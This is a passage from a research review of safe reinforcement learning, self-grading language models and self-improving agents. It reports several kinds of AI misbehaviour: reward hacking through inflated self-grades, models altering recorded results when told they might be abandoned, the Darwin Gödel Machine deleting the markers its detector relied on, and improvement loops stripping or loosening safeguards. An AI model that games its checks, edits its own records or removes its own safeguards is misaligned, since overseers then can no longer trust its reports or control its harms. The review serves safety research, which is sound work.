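The tuned limit reduced violations in three tasks and increased them in two. The car earned more reward but failed three times as often, while the humanoid earned less and failed more often. The drawer result is the most impressive, but the method also tunes how much the agent explores, so the tuned limit may not explain all of the improvement. In the box task, a competing method with a fixed limit and tuned exploration reduced violations to 0.007.

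The two tuned versions make a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in the outer objective for the limit. Changing that objective raised violations in four of the five tasks, including a roughly fortyfold increase in the box task.

Honari and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup. The arm learned the task about as well as versions trained in simulation. They did not run a fixed-limit version for comparison, so the experiment shows that the method works on hardware but not that a self-tuned limit is safer.

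*Meta SAC-Lag* treats the limit as a hyperparameter, a technical setting like the learning rate. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to this for severe harms, such as accidents or damage to expensive robots. It argues that a positive limit confuses defining the problem with tuning the algorithm, and that the limit for these harms should be zero, which would leave nothing to tune.

### A self-set penalty that only grows

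In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) also aim to make unsafe outcomes as rare as possible, but they let the agent work out the penalty. They look for the smallest penalty that makes an unsafe outcome never worthwhile. Their example is an agent that loses one point per step and can reach its goal in two steps or a dangerous state in one. If the agent loses only the usual point for entering the dangerous state, its best policy is to enter it, because that ends the episode sooner. The agent prefers the goal once it would lose more than 2 points for entering the dangerous state.

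For the general case, they derive what they call the Minmax penalty:

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / K

D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy that eventually finishes can take. K, which they call controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It ranges from near 0, when chance determines the outcome, to 1, when the agent's actions fully determine it. If the lowest ordinary reward is worse than this penalty, they use that reward as the penalty instead. They prove that under any penalty harsher than the resulting value, the best policy reaches unsafe states as rarely as possible.

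An agent cannot easily measure D or K, so the practical version uses the agent's predictions of future reward. It records the highest and lowest predictions so far, and the penalty is the gap between them, or the worst single reward if that is larger. Both records start at zero and can only move apart, so the penalty never shrinks. When the agent falls into lava, it receives the current penalty, its predictions for nearby positions drop, and the gap may widen. The agent learned a larger penalty when slips were more frequent in a grid world where some moves slipped at random.

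The harder test used a version of the Safety Gym navigation task in which any collision ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learner, a Lagrangian method and another constrained method, with ten runs each and cost limits of zero. The other three methods kept relatively high failure rates because they had learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky routes. The self-set penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns, because the task rewarded every movement towards the goal and the safer agent took detours.

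Letting the agent set its penalty worked here because nothing in the procedure favors a low one. The environment defines which states are unsafe, and the formula uses the agent's predictions to set a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward the agent could get. A meta-gradient that optimized return could have used the same predictions to lower the penalty.

The one-way movement is probably only part of the explanation. With a limit of zero, λ can't fall under the standard rule either, because the cost is never below the limit. The Minmax penalty also has the right scale because it grows with the agent's expectations, whereas λ reaches that scale only through repeated violations.

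However, the approach covers only unsafe outcomes that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. In an example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, breaking a vase would carry the same penalty as hitting a baby. Their agents were also very risk-averse.

### Moving limits in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods change the limit during training or use but don't let the agent control its final or total value. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a loose limit so that the agent can explore, then tightens it on a fixed schedule that the agent's results don't affect. If the developer wants a final limit of 25 and starts at three times that value, the limit falls linearly from 75 to 25 over a set number of rounds.

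*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes a total safety budget and adjusts how much safety cost each action may incur. Split evenly, a budget of 10 over 100 steps allows 0.1 per step. If the agent uses 8 units in the first 50 steps, it has 2 left, or 0.04 per step. Past harm therefore tightens the limit, unlike in procedures that relax a limit when the agent keeps exceeding it.

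Other methods have to estimate the limit. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) shows that cautious estimates reduce both violations and reward, while optimistic estimates increase both. It proposes a parameter that adjusts how cautious the estimate is. Tuning that parameter to maximise reward would tend to favour optimistic estimates.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes a method that tightens an agent's safety constraints when the agent will have to adapt to changing conditions faster than it can. Tightening them in that situation is right, but the method relies on an estimate of how fast the agent can adapt. If that estimate were too high, the constraints would stay loose when conditions were changing too fast for the agent.

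*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* learns both the cost function and the limit from preferences, so reward doesn't drive the limit. For convenience, it sets the limit to zero and lets the learned cost function compensate. This is mathematically harmless, but an inspector can no longer tell from the limit how much harm the system tolerates.

The outer objective matters most in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026), a proposal for AI agents that hand tasks to other agents. A network chooses a safety weight between 0 and 1 for each situation, and the remaining weight goes to efficiency. The safety weight influences how much authority the main agent hands over. Sun expects the network to raise the weight in dangerous situations, such as when a patient's condition worsens, and proves that a higher weight never makes the resulting policy less safe.

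The proof doesn't show that the network will choose a higher weight. Its outer objective is to minimise

weight × safety loss + (1 − weight) × efficiency loss

and the weight it is choosing appears in that formula. Suppose 4% of decisions are unsafe, a safety loss of 0.04, and the efficiency loss is 0.01. Moving the weight from 1 to 0 cuts the total from 0.04 to 0.01 even if no decision changes. As Sun writes the formula, both losses are averages over all situations, so this direct effect pushes the weight the same way for a stable patient and a deteriorating one.

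As a second safeguard in Sun's design, the user caps the probability of an unsafe decision, for example at 5%. The cap applies whatever weight the network picks, so the user sets the guaranteed minimum level of safety. Sun proposes tests in medicine, finance and education, but the April 2026 version reports no results from them.

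## Models that grade themselves or write their own rewards

In the methods described so far, the agent had no influence over the cost measurement, which came from a simulator's collision counter or, in Safe RLHF, from a fixed cost model. Other procedures let the system being trained grade its own work, help produce its next judge, or write to the records its developers read.

Most experiments on these procedures measure the quality of answers, code or papers rather than safety. They are still relevant to safety because a judge that scores too generously hides problems, just as the speed robot's faulty sensor did.

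### A language model as its own judge

The reward model in ordinary RLHF is fixed too, so it can't improve along with the language model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove this bottleneck by giving one model both jobs. They trained Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Then they ran a loop:

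1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model under training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the procedure averages the grades.
4. The procedure pairs the answer with the highest grade and the one with the lowest, and discards the pair if the grades are equal.
5. Training makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

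The resulting model both writes and grades the answers in the next round. With GPT-4 as the referee, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% before the loop to 20.44% after two rounds. Its grading also improved slightly, although it received no new grading examples. The share of answer pairs it ranked in the same order as humans rose from 78.7% to 81.7%.

Part of the gain may only reflect longer answers, because the average answer more than doubled in length and judges tend to prefer long ones. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. The grading criteria were relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and did not include avoiding harm. Yuan and colleagues suggested that a judge that improves each round might learn to catch harder safety problems, but they ran no safety evaluation.

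People kept control of the grading instructions, and their choice had a large effect. The same early model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used the instructions Yuan and colleagues chose, but on only 26.6% when it used an alternative set.

### Inflated grades and fading signals

Yuan and colleagues' loop has some protection against inflated grades, because it uses only the difference between two grades. A model that gave every answer a 5 would produce no training pairs. The protection disappears if the grade itself is the reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if a model can always give itself the top grade of 1 and honest work earns at most r, taking the top grade is better by at least 1 − r at every step.

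They then tested two small models on classifying film reviews, simple arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In one version an outside measure set the reward, in another the model also graded itself but the grade had no effect, and in the last its own grade was the reward. On summaries, the reward in the self-graded version climbed to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, quality was about 0.20. (The measure was overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 is less bad than it looks.)

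Some of this was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect. When the grade was the reward, they overrated them by about 0.92. Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where each answer was clearly right or wrong. But clear answers did not remove the problem, since one model got 75% of its arithmetic right and still inflated its grades.

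Self-grading can also work well for a while and then fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems and asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward rose with the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy climbed from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as a version trained on the true answers. When training continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one, and these raised the probability it gave to "Yes".

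A panel of four models as judges gave a smoother reward but the same collapse, because the writer found phrases that most of them accepted. Keeping the judge fixed did not reliably prevent the collapse either, since accuracy peaked and then declined with two of the fixed judges. Showing the judge the true answer in 10% of its prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy slipped only slightly.

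A developer would have seen no sign of trouble if they had stopped the first experiment at 90%, or if they had watched only the reward, however long it ran. For safety grades, a small set of cases that people had labelled as safe or unsafe would take the place of the true answers.

Repeated rounds can also weaken the training signal. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding loop for four rounds on a smaller Llama model and had an outside model score the pairs of answers. The score gap between the better and worse answers shrank ninefold because the model's worst answers improved along with its best. When two answers are nearly alike, making one more likely and the other less likely has almost no net effect.

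The main remedy was to take the worse answer from the original model whenever that model's answer scored lower. This raised the best win rate against a GPT-4 model from 19.69% to 29.06%, and a second refinement added only 0.38 points. This form of drift stalls improvement rather than lowering the standard, but the remedy, like the previous one, ties training to something the latest model can't change.

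Some methods use no judge and reward whichever answer the model gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training makes the model converge on its most probable answer, right or wrong. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%, it will end up giving the wrong answer every time.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A model can exploit a fixed judge, but a judge that changes with the model it grades can drift along with it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let judges change only at set times, and only if they do better on fixed data. The title refers to the Gödel Machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, and to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors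 do.

The system searches for better code and instructions to put around a language model, without changing the model's weights. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the next section covers, it keeps an archive of versions and edits them to make new ones. Each version contains task agents (such as a programmer), judges (such as a code reviewer), and a meta-agent that edits the versions. The meta-agent can change everything except the program that runs the search and records the scores.

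The search proceeds in epochs:

1. One judge of each kind grades the task agents' work for the whole epoch without changing.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers and tests them on fixed data with known answers, such as papers with accept-or-reject decisions, human-graded proofs, or code that is known to pass or fail its tests.
3. At the end of the epoch, the candidate with the highest score on the fixed data becomes the judge. The current judge wins ties.
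4. If the judge has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each candidate's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values that fit its record. Five correct verdicts out of five give an estimate of 0.61, and 50 out of 50 give 0.94, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win the comparison.

Old scores must be erased when the judge changes because a lenient judge may pass work that a strict one would fail. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off in a test on paper writing, the ranking of agents barely changed after a new judge arrived, and outdated scores piled up until replacements stopped.

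They compared the system with a similar search in which the judges stayed fixed. The table gives the best agent from each search.

| Task | Measure | Judges replaced | Judges fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | Tasks passed | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot (shorter programming tasks) | Tasks passed | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Writing research papers | Accepted by four automated reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% |
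| Writing Olympiad-level proofs | Mean grade out of 7 from three automated graders | 4.33 | 3.73 |

The DeepSWE result rests on only 28 final test tasks and one search per method. The difference was 23 tasks against 21. On Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166. The proof writers tied at equal search budgets, and the gap appeared only later in the search. One of the three proof graders also came from the new system. Without that grader, the new prover scored 4.03, against 3.60 for the fixed-judge version and 4.08 for a prover designed by human engineers.

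Better judging probably explains little of the DeepSWE gain. The system replaced the code reviewer eleven times, and the winning programmer appeared after the third replacement. Iacob and colleagues report that every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all code, whether or not it passed the tests, and so did little to guide the search. The gain more likely came from code that the programmer and the reviewer share. Of the accepted changes to code, 83% affected both, so work on the reviewer may have improved the programmer directly.

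The last reviewer was much stricter than its predecessors. On the same set of patches, it accepted 19% of those that failed the tests, compared with 85% for its predecessors. It also accepted fewer of those that passed, 47% compared with 89%.

### Correcting a bias towards machine-written papers

Language models that act as judges often favour text like their own. Iacob and colleagues cite evidence that this self-preference is linked to a model's ability to recognise its own writing, and that it persists even when the model's own text is worse.

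In the paper-writing experiment, the reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted 45% of human-written test papers but between 64% and 86% of machine-written ones. In a separate test with a weaker language model, a reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers, although half of the human papers in the dataset had been rejected. When the system could replace the reviewer, the final acceptance rate was still about 90%.

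To correct the bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted. They then scored candidates for the next epoch as follows:

½ × accuracy on good papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad papers + ¼ × share of the collected papers rejected

The first two terms come from the fixed data. The search selected a reviewer whose instructions included the warning "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." It accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the new system's writers. Its accuracy on the fixed data was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the biased one.

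This was a real correction, and the loss of accuracy was modest. But no human expert read the machine-written papers, so the experiment can't show whether the new reviewer judges them correctly. The third term rewards it for rejecting every collected paper, including any good ones. But if the machine-written papers were worse on average, equal acceptance rates would still be too generous.

### How much worse a new judge can be

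Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from choosing the wrong judge. Let Q be a judge's exact score on the fixed data, and suppose every estimate is within η of the exact score. Because the new judge has the highest estimate,

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If η is 0.03 and the old judge scores 0.80, the new one scores at least 0.74. By the same reasoning, the new judge scores within 2η of the best candidate in the comparison. Losses therefore can't build up over many replacements as long as earlier judges remain candidates. If the system dropped them, five replacements at η = 0.03 could lower the score by up to 0.30.

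In practice, η may be larger. A judge with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 gets a cautious estimate of about 0.73, so η is at least 0.07 and the guarantee allows a fall of about 0.14. The actual risk is smaller when all candidates have had a similar number of trials, because caution then lowers their estimates by similar amounts.

The correction for machine-written papers weakens the guarantee further. Each replacement changes the collected papers and therefore the score that the next judge has to maximise. The bound must then subtract the most this change can move any judge's score, which can be as much as 0.25 because the collected papers carry a quarter of the weight.

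The most important limitation is that Q covers only the fixed data. If the data contain no safety cases, a new judge can lose all ability to recognise danger without breaking the bound. A few safety cases may not be enough. If they make up 5% of the data, a judge that gets them all wrong loses at most 0.05, within the 0.06 permitted when η is 0.03. To protect safety, the system would need to require a separate minimum score on safety cases, regardless of gains elsewhere.

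The Polyglot search produced a small example of how this might happen. The first code reviewer it promoted was instructed to pass a patch only if it had no clear defect in areas that included security and data loss. A later reviewer's instructions added that, for files that look security-related, it should "fail only for an actual exposed secret or dangerous permission". This may have been a sensible way to reduce false alarms, and the later reviewer scored better on the fixed data. But those data recorded whether people had accepted or rejected each change, and Iacob and colleagues did not test whether the new reviewer missed more security problems.

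They acknowledge that weak or biased fixed data would let judges drift. Good data keep judges accurate but also limit them to the distinctions in the data.

### Agents that write reward functions

An agent can also influence training by writing the reward function for another learner. Iacob and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. An agent was given a one-sentence task description and wrote a reward function in code. A fixed program then used that reward only to train a new robot policy, which it scored by a separate measure.

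During the search, the task was to walk forward at a set speed. One version kept this task the same throughout, while in the other the researchers added a wall-like obstacle partway through and later a wider one. The final test was to write a reward for jumping as high as possible, which was not part of the search.

Each version had five searches, and the best agent from each search wrote six jumping rewards. The robot's average maximum height was 0.365 metres with the obstacles and 0.306 without. All five searches with obstacles led to at least one successful jump, compared with three of the five without. Reward functions that failed to load scored zero, but these failures can't explain the whole difference, because the medians differed by about as much (0.361 and 0.302).

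The experiment sensibly let the agent choose what to reward and how heavily, while people chose the walking and jumping measures and the schedule of obstacles. But whoever writes a reward function also decides which penalties it contains. The jumping score measured only the height of the robot's body, so penalising hard landings would not have raised the score and might have lowered it. Iacob and colleagues report no measure of falls or damage. An agent training a language model would have the same incentive to leave out penalties for harmful answers if its developers judged it only on the model's helpfulness.

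### Altered training records

Even when people choose the measurements, a system that can run code during training may be able to change the records. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful acts that the training reward did not encourage in *The Missing Half*. Such acts differ from ordinary reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward itself.

The researchers trained eight small models on normal programming problems and rewarded code that passed the tests. They also added background information to the models' instructions. In some scenarios, a model read that its results went into a file and that its developers might abandon it if it performed poorly. The instructions asked directly for a harmful act in 36 scenarios, hinted at one in another 36, and gave only background in the remaining 36. Automated checks looked for ten types of harmful act, including changing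 recorded results, damaging data and sending out private information. A scenario counted as risky if at least one such act occurred during training.

When given only background information, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved riskily in 74.4% of scenarios. It was an outlier, as the other seven models ranged from 3.3% to 29.2%. Changing recorded results was more widespread. Five of the eight models did it in about 67% or more of the scenarios that tested for it, and one did it every time. The percentages for individual acts are rough because each type of act had only three or four background scenarios.

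Two models that reason at length before answering had some of the lowest rates, at 3.3% and 5.8%, apparently because they focused on the programming problem and ignored the background information. When the researchers put the same information in a file that the models had to find and read, their rates rose to 84.2% and 69.2%.

In another test, three copies of one model competed with each other during training, and each had access to its own recorded accuracy. All three altered the records, but the copy with the highest accuracy did so least often.

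The behaviour also depended on the choice of reward. In a scenario that openly asked for a harmful act, the programming reward alone soon reduced the behaviour to a low level, because the model tended to earn little by writing harmful code instead of solving the problem. When Zhang and colleagues added a reward for following instructions, the behaviour became more frequent during training. Training the models to refuse harmful requests helped two of them but made little difference to Llama.

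Zhang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, which they expect to be sporadic in current practice. Their results show that small models can alter records without any reward for it, and that a developer shouldn't rely on a log that the trained system can edit. The results don't show how often models alter records in commercial training.

The obvious precaution is to run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, some sandboxes allow access to both by default, and several publicly available training programs use no sandbox at all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a self-improving agent scored 100% on one set of tests when it could reach the expected answers and 68.1% when it could not.

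## Self-improving agents that can edit their own safeguards

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own program. In one experiment, its developers wanted it to stop a language model from inventing the results of commands the model had never run. One version earned a perfect score by removing the log entries that the developers' detector used to identify invented results.

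*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the episode in an appendix. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a command and its output as ordinary text when its history grew very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. To catch this, the developers made the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. Finding those markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call.

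Each version could score up to 2 points, averaged over three programming tasks. It earned one point for not inventing tool use and another for using real tools in every call. Over 150 rounds, version 96 reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Version 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications to the original. It had replaced the markers the detector looked for with a differently labelled record, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the model still invented tool use. A comment in the new code described this as a "structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying.

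The agent gamed the test even though the developers controlled it. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they found that agents cheated more often when they could see the code. But the detector relied on markers that the agent's own program wrote, so the agent could change the measurement without touching the detector.

### How an agent keeps or rejects a change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide self-improvement into changes to the language model itself and changes to the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. Many researchers call these surroundings the harness. Editing a harness is usually faster than retraining a model and easier to undo. It typically works as a loop:

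1. A language model proposes an edit to the current harness.
2. A program runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks.
3. An acceptance gate, which is a rule for comparing the results, keeps or rejects the new version.
4. The next edit starts from whichever version the loop kept.

The Darwin Gödel Machine archived any new version of its agent that ran and could still edit code, because a weak version might lead to a better one later. Higher-scoring versions were more likely to be edited again. In the main experiment, the agent solved 20% of SWE-bench programming tasks at the start and 50% after 80 rounds.

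*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a stricter gate that rejects an edit if performance falls on either of two sets of tasks. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the paper warns that higher-stakes edits need a stronger gate than one based on pass rates.

When a harness contains safety rules, the acceptance gate determines which changes to those rules are kept. If the gate counts only completed tasks, task success is the outer objective, and nothing in the loop favors keeping a safeguard that slows the agent down. Adding a safety test to the gate can fail to solve this problem when safeguards overlap.

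### Why a missing safeguard may not show

Suppose the speed robot has two limiters, either of which can hold its speed at 2, and each uses energy worth half a point of reward. With both limiters, the robot earns 15. Removing one raises the reward to 15.5 and leaves the speed and safety cost unchanged, so a gate that compares reward and safety cost will accept the change. Removing the other would let the speed jump to 5, which a safety test would catch. The loop therefore ends with one limiter and a perfect safety record, but nothing will limit the robot's speed if that limiter fails.

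*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) calls the removal of a safeguard masked when another safeguard still prevents the harm. The experiments used an AI assistant that keeps notes of login details for several apps. Some tasks included a trap, a note containing another user's working login. An automatic check recorded harm if the assistant used that person's account for anything beyond logging in. The harness contained four safeguards, and So and colleagues measured harm under all 16 combinations of them.

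| Safeguard | What it does | Harm with no other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Owner label | Names the owner of each note | 0% |
| Credential match | Allows a noted login only if it matches the requester's own | 0.8% |
| General caution | Forbids acting on another person's account | 16.7% |
| Account check | Requires a look at the account's owner after login | 41.7% |

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harm rate was 69.2% with no safeguards and zero with all four. The account check looks less effective than it is because the automatic scoring counted looking at the wrong account as misuse.

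So and colleagues treat a harness as protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. Its safety margin is the smallest number of deletions that would push harm above that level. The full harness has a margin of 2, because deleting both the owner label and the credential match leaves two weaker safeguards, which allow a harm rate of 5.8%. A harness with the owner label and the two weaker safeguards has a margin of 1, because deleting the label leaves the same pair. The owner label alone also has a margin of 1. All three harnesses had a measured harm rate of zero, so testing their current behaviour could not tell them apart.

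The usual batch had 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. If the new harness is still protected, each trap leads to harm at most 5% of the time, so the chance that four traps reveal new harm is at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The measured rate of new harm after masked deletions was 1.6%, which lowers that chance to about 6%. After deletions that left the harness unprotected, the rate was 42.2%, which raises the chance to about 89%.

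A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. So and colleagues rescored their recorded decisions by subtracting λ points for each unit of new harm. In the login tasks, raising λ from 0 to 20 lowered the acceptance rate from 42% to 17% for deletions that exposed the user to harm, but only from 57% to 56% for masked deletions. The penalty multiplies the harm recorded in the batch, which is nearly always zero after a masked deletion.

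### Deletions that pass by luck

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, usually for eight rounds each. In 393 loops, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, to test which gate rules would allow it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

The simplest gate, called greedy, accepts any new version that solves more tasks in the batch than the old one. Removing a safeguard made almost no difference to success in the login tasks, yet the greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Because results vary from run to run, this gate would also accept more than a third of edits that change nothing. Five of the six loops that used this gate ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left.

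A significance test makes such accidents rarer. The paired test used by So and colleagues ignores every task on which both versions succeed or both fail. If the versions are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose four tasks remain and the new version wins them all. The probability of this happening by luck is 1/16, or about 6%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the gate rejects the edit. With five wins out of five, the probability is 1/32, or about 3%, so the gate accepts the edit.

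With this test, the acceptance rate for deletions fell to 4%, and none of the six loops lost protection. But the test slowed progress. The gate accepted a genuine improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of simulated decisions, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The small remaining risk also accumulates. So and colleagues projected that 19% of loops would be unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

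*TAME* (2026) describes gates that handle accumulating error by spreading a fixed allowance for it over the whole run. In So and colleagues' simulations, such a gate almost eliminated the risk in the login tasks but also rejected most small improvements.

Significance tests can be well worth their caution when the concern is ordinary performance. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a gate based on a paired test reduced the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 settings and gave the highest final score in all 20. The balance is less favourable in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), where safeguards on the selection of changes cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Both papers are mainly concerned with lost capability, and a gate that is very good at preventing that can still let an agent lose its safeguards.

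### Deletions that raise task success

Some safeguards do hinder an agent's work. The other test environment from So and colleagues simulates a computer operations service, where an agent clears out old files and locks. The traps are hints that would lead the agent to delete something still in use. One safeguard tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything, which uses one of its permitted steps.

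When the agent had only three steps per job, it completed 30% of ordinary jobs with all four safeguards and 100% with none. A significance test can't prevent the agent from deleting safeguards in such a case, because the gain is real. Seven of twelve loops lost protection with the test, compared with eleven of twelve under the greedy gate.

Across all recorded deletion tests, the paired gate accepted 9 of the 292 deletions that had little or no real effect on success and 46 of the 92 that had a clear benefit. It therefore stops most deletions that would otherwise pass by luck, but also half of the beneficial ones.

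Larger batches make the problem worse. To show this, So and colleagues gave the agent a fourth step, so that asking the owner did not in itself lower task success. They then made some owners fail to answer, which let the researchers control exactly how much the safeguard lowered task success. When it did so by 15 percentage points, all six loops with 40-task batches lost protection, while all six with 20-task batches kept it.

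The difference comes from the arithmetic of the paired test. About nine tenths of the tasks in a batch are ordinary jobs, and the old version fails 15% of those because the owner doesn't respond. The new version therefore gets about three wins in a batch of 20, fewer than the five it needs, but five or six in a batch of 40. More generally, the smallest gain a test can detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a developer who doubles the batch to make the gate more reliable also makes it more sensitive to the performance lost to each safeguard.

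With 120-task batches, five of six loops lost protection even when the safeguard lowered the score by only 3 points. This result is less reliable because the batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed the decision to accept 4 of the 10 deletions in the two sets of 120-task loops.

The 18 loops with free rewriting suggest that a similar pressure exists when nobody plants deletions. The model seldom removed whole safeguards, but it trimmed the checks inside them. Seven of ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. Under one proposed rewrite, the agent would check an account's owner only when the owner was "uncertain or not clearly you". With that rule as the only safeguard, the harm rate was 63%, compared with 38% under the original wording.

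### Safe with one model and unsafe with another

So and colleagues also tried gates that test directly for harm. One rejected a new version if any trap in the batch caused new harm. Another ran 120 extra harm tests on each version. The table compares them with other gates on the login tasks, with six loops each. Margins are for DeepSeek, the model used in the loops. The last column shows how often the final harnesses misused logins when run with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

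| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Harm under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with 120 extra harm tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, tested with each safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The extra harm tests kept every loop safe under DeepSeek, but in five of the six final harnesses, one more deletion could have caused a failure. Harm tests work much better when safeguards don't overlap. In a version of the operations service where each trap had only one safeguard against it, the gate with 120 extra tests rejected all 23 harmful deletions that the greedy gate would have accepted.

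One self-improvement loop shows that a good safety result can be misleading. Its gate checked every trap in the batch and detected no new harm as it accepted three safeguard deletions in a row, leaving only the credential match. The resulting harness misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. The original harness had no misuse with either model.

DeepSeek behaved safely with either the owner label or the credential match, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the label. With Qwen3-30B, final harnesses that kept the label and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for those without the label. This difference matters because developers may switch to a cheaper model, or a provider may update the one they use. The danger was specific to weaker models, as two stronger ones misused logins in at most 5% of runs with the same one-safeguard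 harness.

### Freezing safeguards and testing their removal

The simplest remedy is to prevent the agent from making lasting changes to its safety text. In four free-rewriting loops run by So and colleagues, a program restored the original safety text after every edit. The final harnesses caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. They also completed more ordinary tasks than harnesses from any other free-rewriting loops.

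Freezing text works only if the developer knows which text matters for safety. One of the four harnesses gained a tip outside the frozen section that discouraged extra account checks. Three runs of GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, had a similar problem. All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word, but two had turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored details. Neither caused harm with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused logins in 2 of 40 runs under one harness and 5 of 40 under the other, compared with none of 80 under the original.

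The other remedy measures the margin directly. Before accepting an edit, the gate removes each remaining safeguard in turn and tests whether the agent is still safe without it. For the speed robot, the gate would block the removal of the first limiter, because the robot would then be unsafe without the second. This test kept all six login loops protected without reducing task success. It also protected every loop in the three-step operations service, but the agents' completion rate for ordinary jobs was 35 percentage points lower than under the greedy gate. Freezing only the instruction to ask the owner protected every loop in that service and lowered the completion rate by about 5 points.

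Testing removals has weaknesses too. Four of the six final login harnesses had a margin of 1, partly because 30 test runs per removal give a noisy estimate. The gate also checks whether whole safeguards are present and effective, so it can miss a change in their wording. It let the credential match weaken in all three free-rewriting loops where the researchers tried it.

These experiments cannot show how often agents erode their safeguards in commercial use. They cover two environments with one type of harm each, and in most loops the researchers introduced the deletions themselves. Strong models often behave safely without being told to. In a simulated shop, for example, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes even after the researchers had deleted the instruction to do so.

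So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before testing them, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, only 7 came out as predicted. In five of the other seven, the effect went in the expected direction but was smaller or larger than forecast, and in two, a gate that checked for harm did worse than expected. They found their explanation of deletions by luck, after an earlier prediction that deletions would bring real gains in the login tasks failed to replicate. The masking mechanism is still well supported, because it follows almost directly from the definition and agrees with the measured harm rates, but the exact break points are less certain.

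### Old approvals after a rule change

A safeguard can also fail while its code stays the same, if the rules around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that need permission before each protected action. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them more efficient, and were told that the programs must still obey every permission rule.

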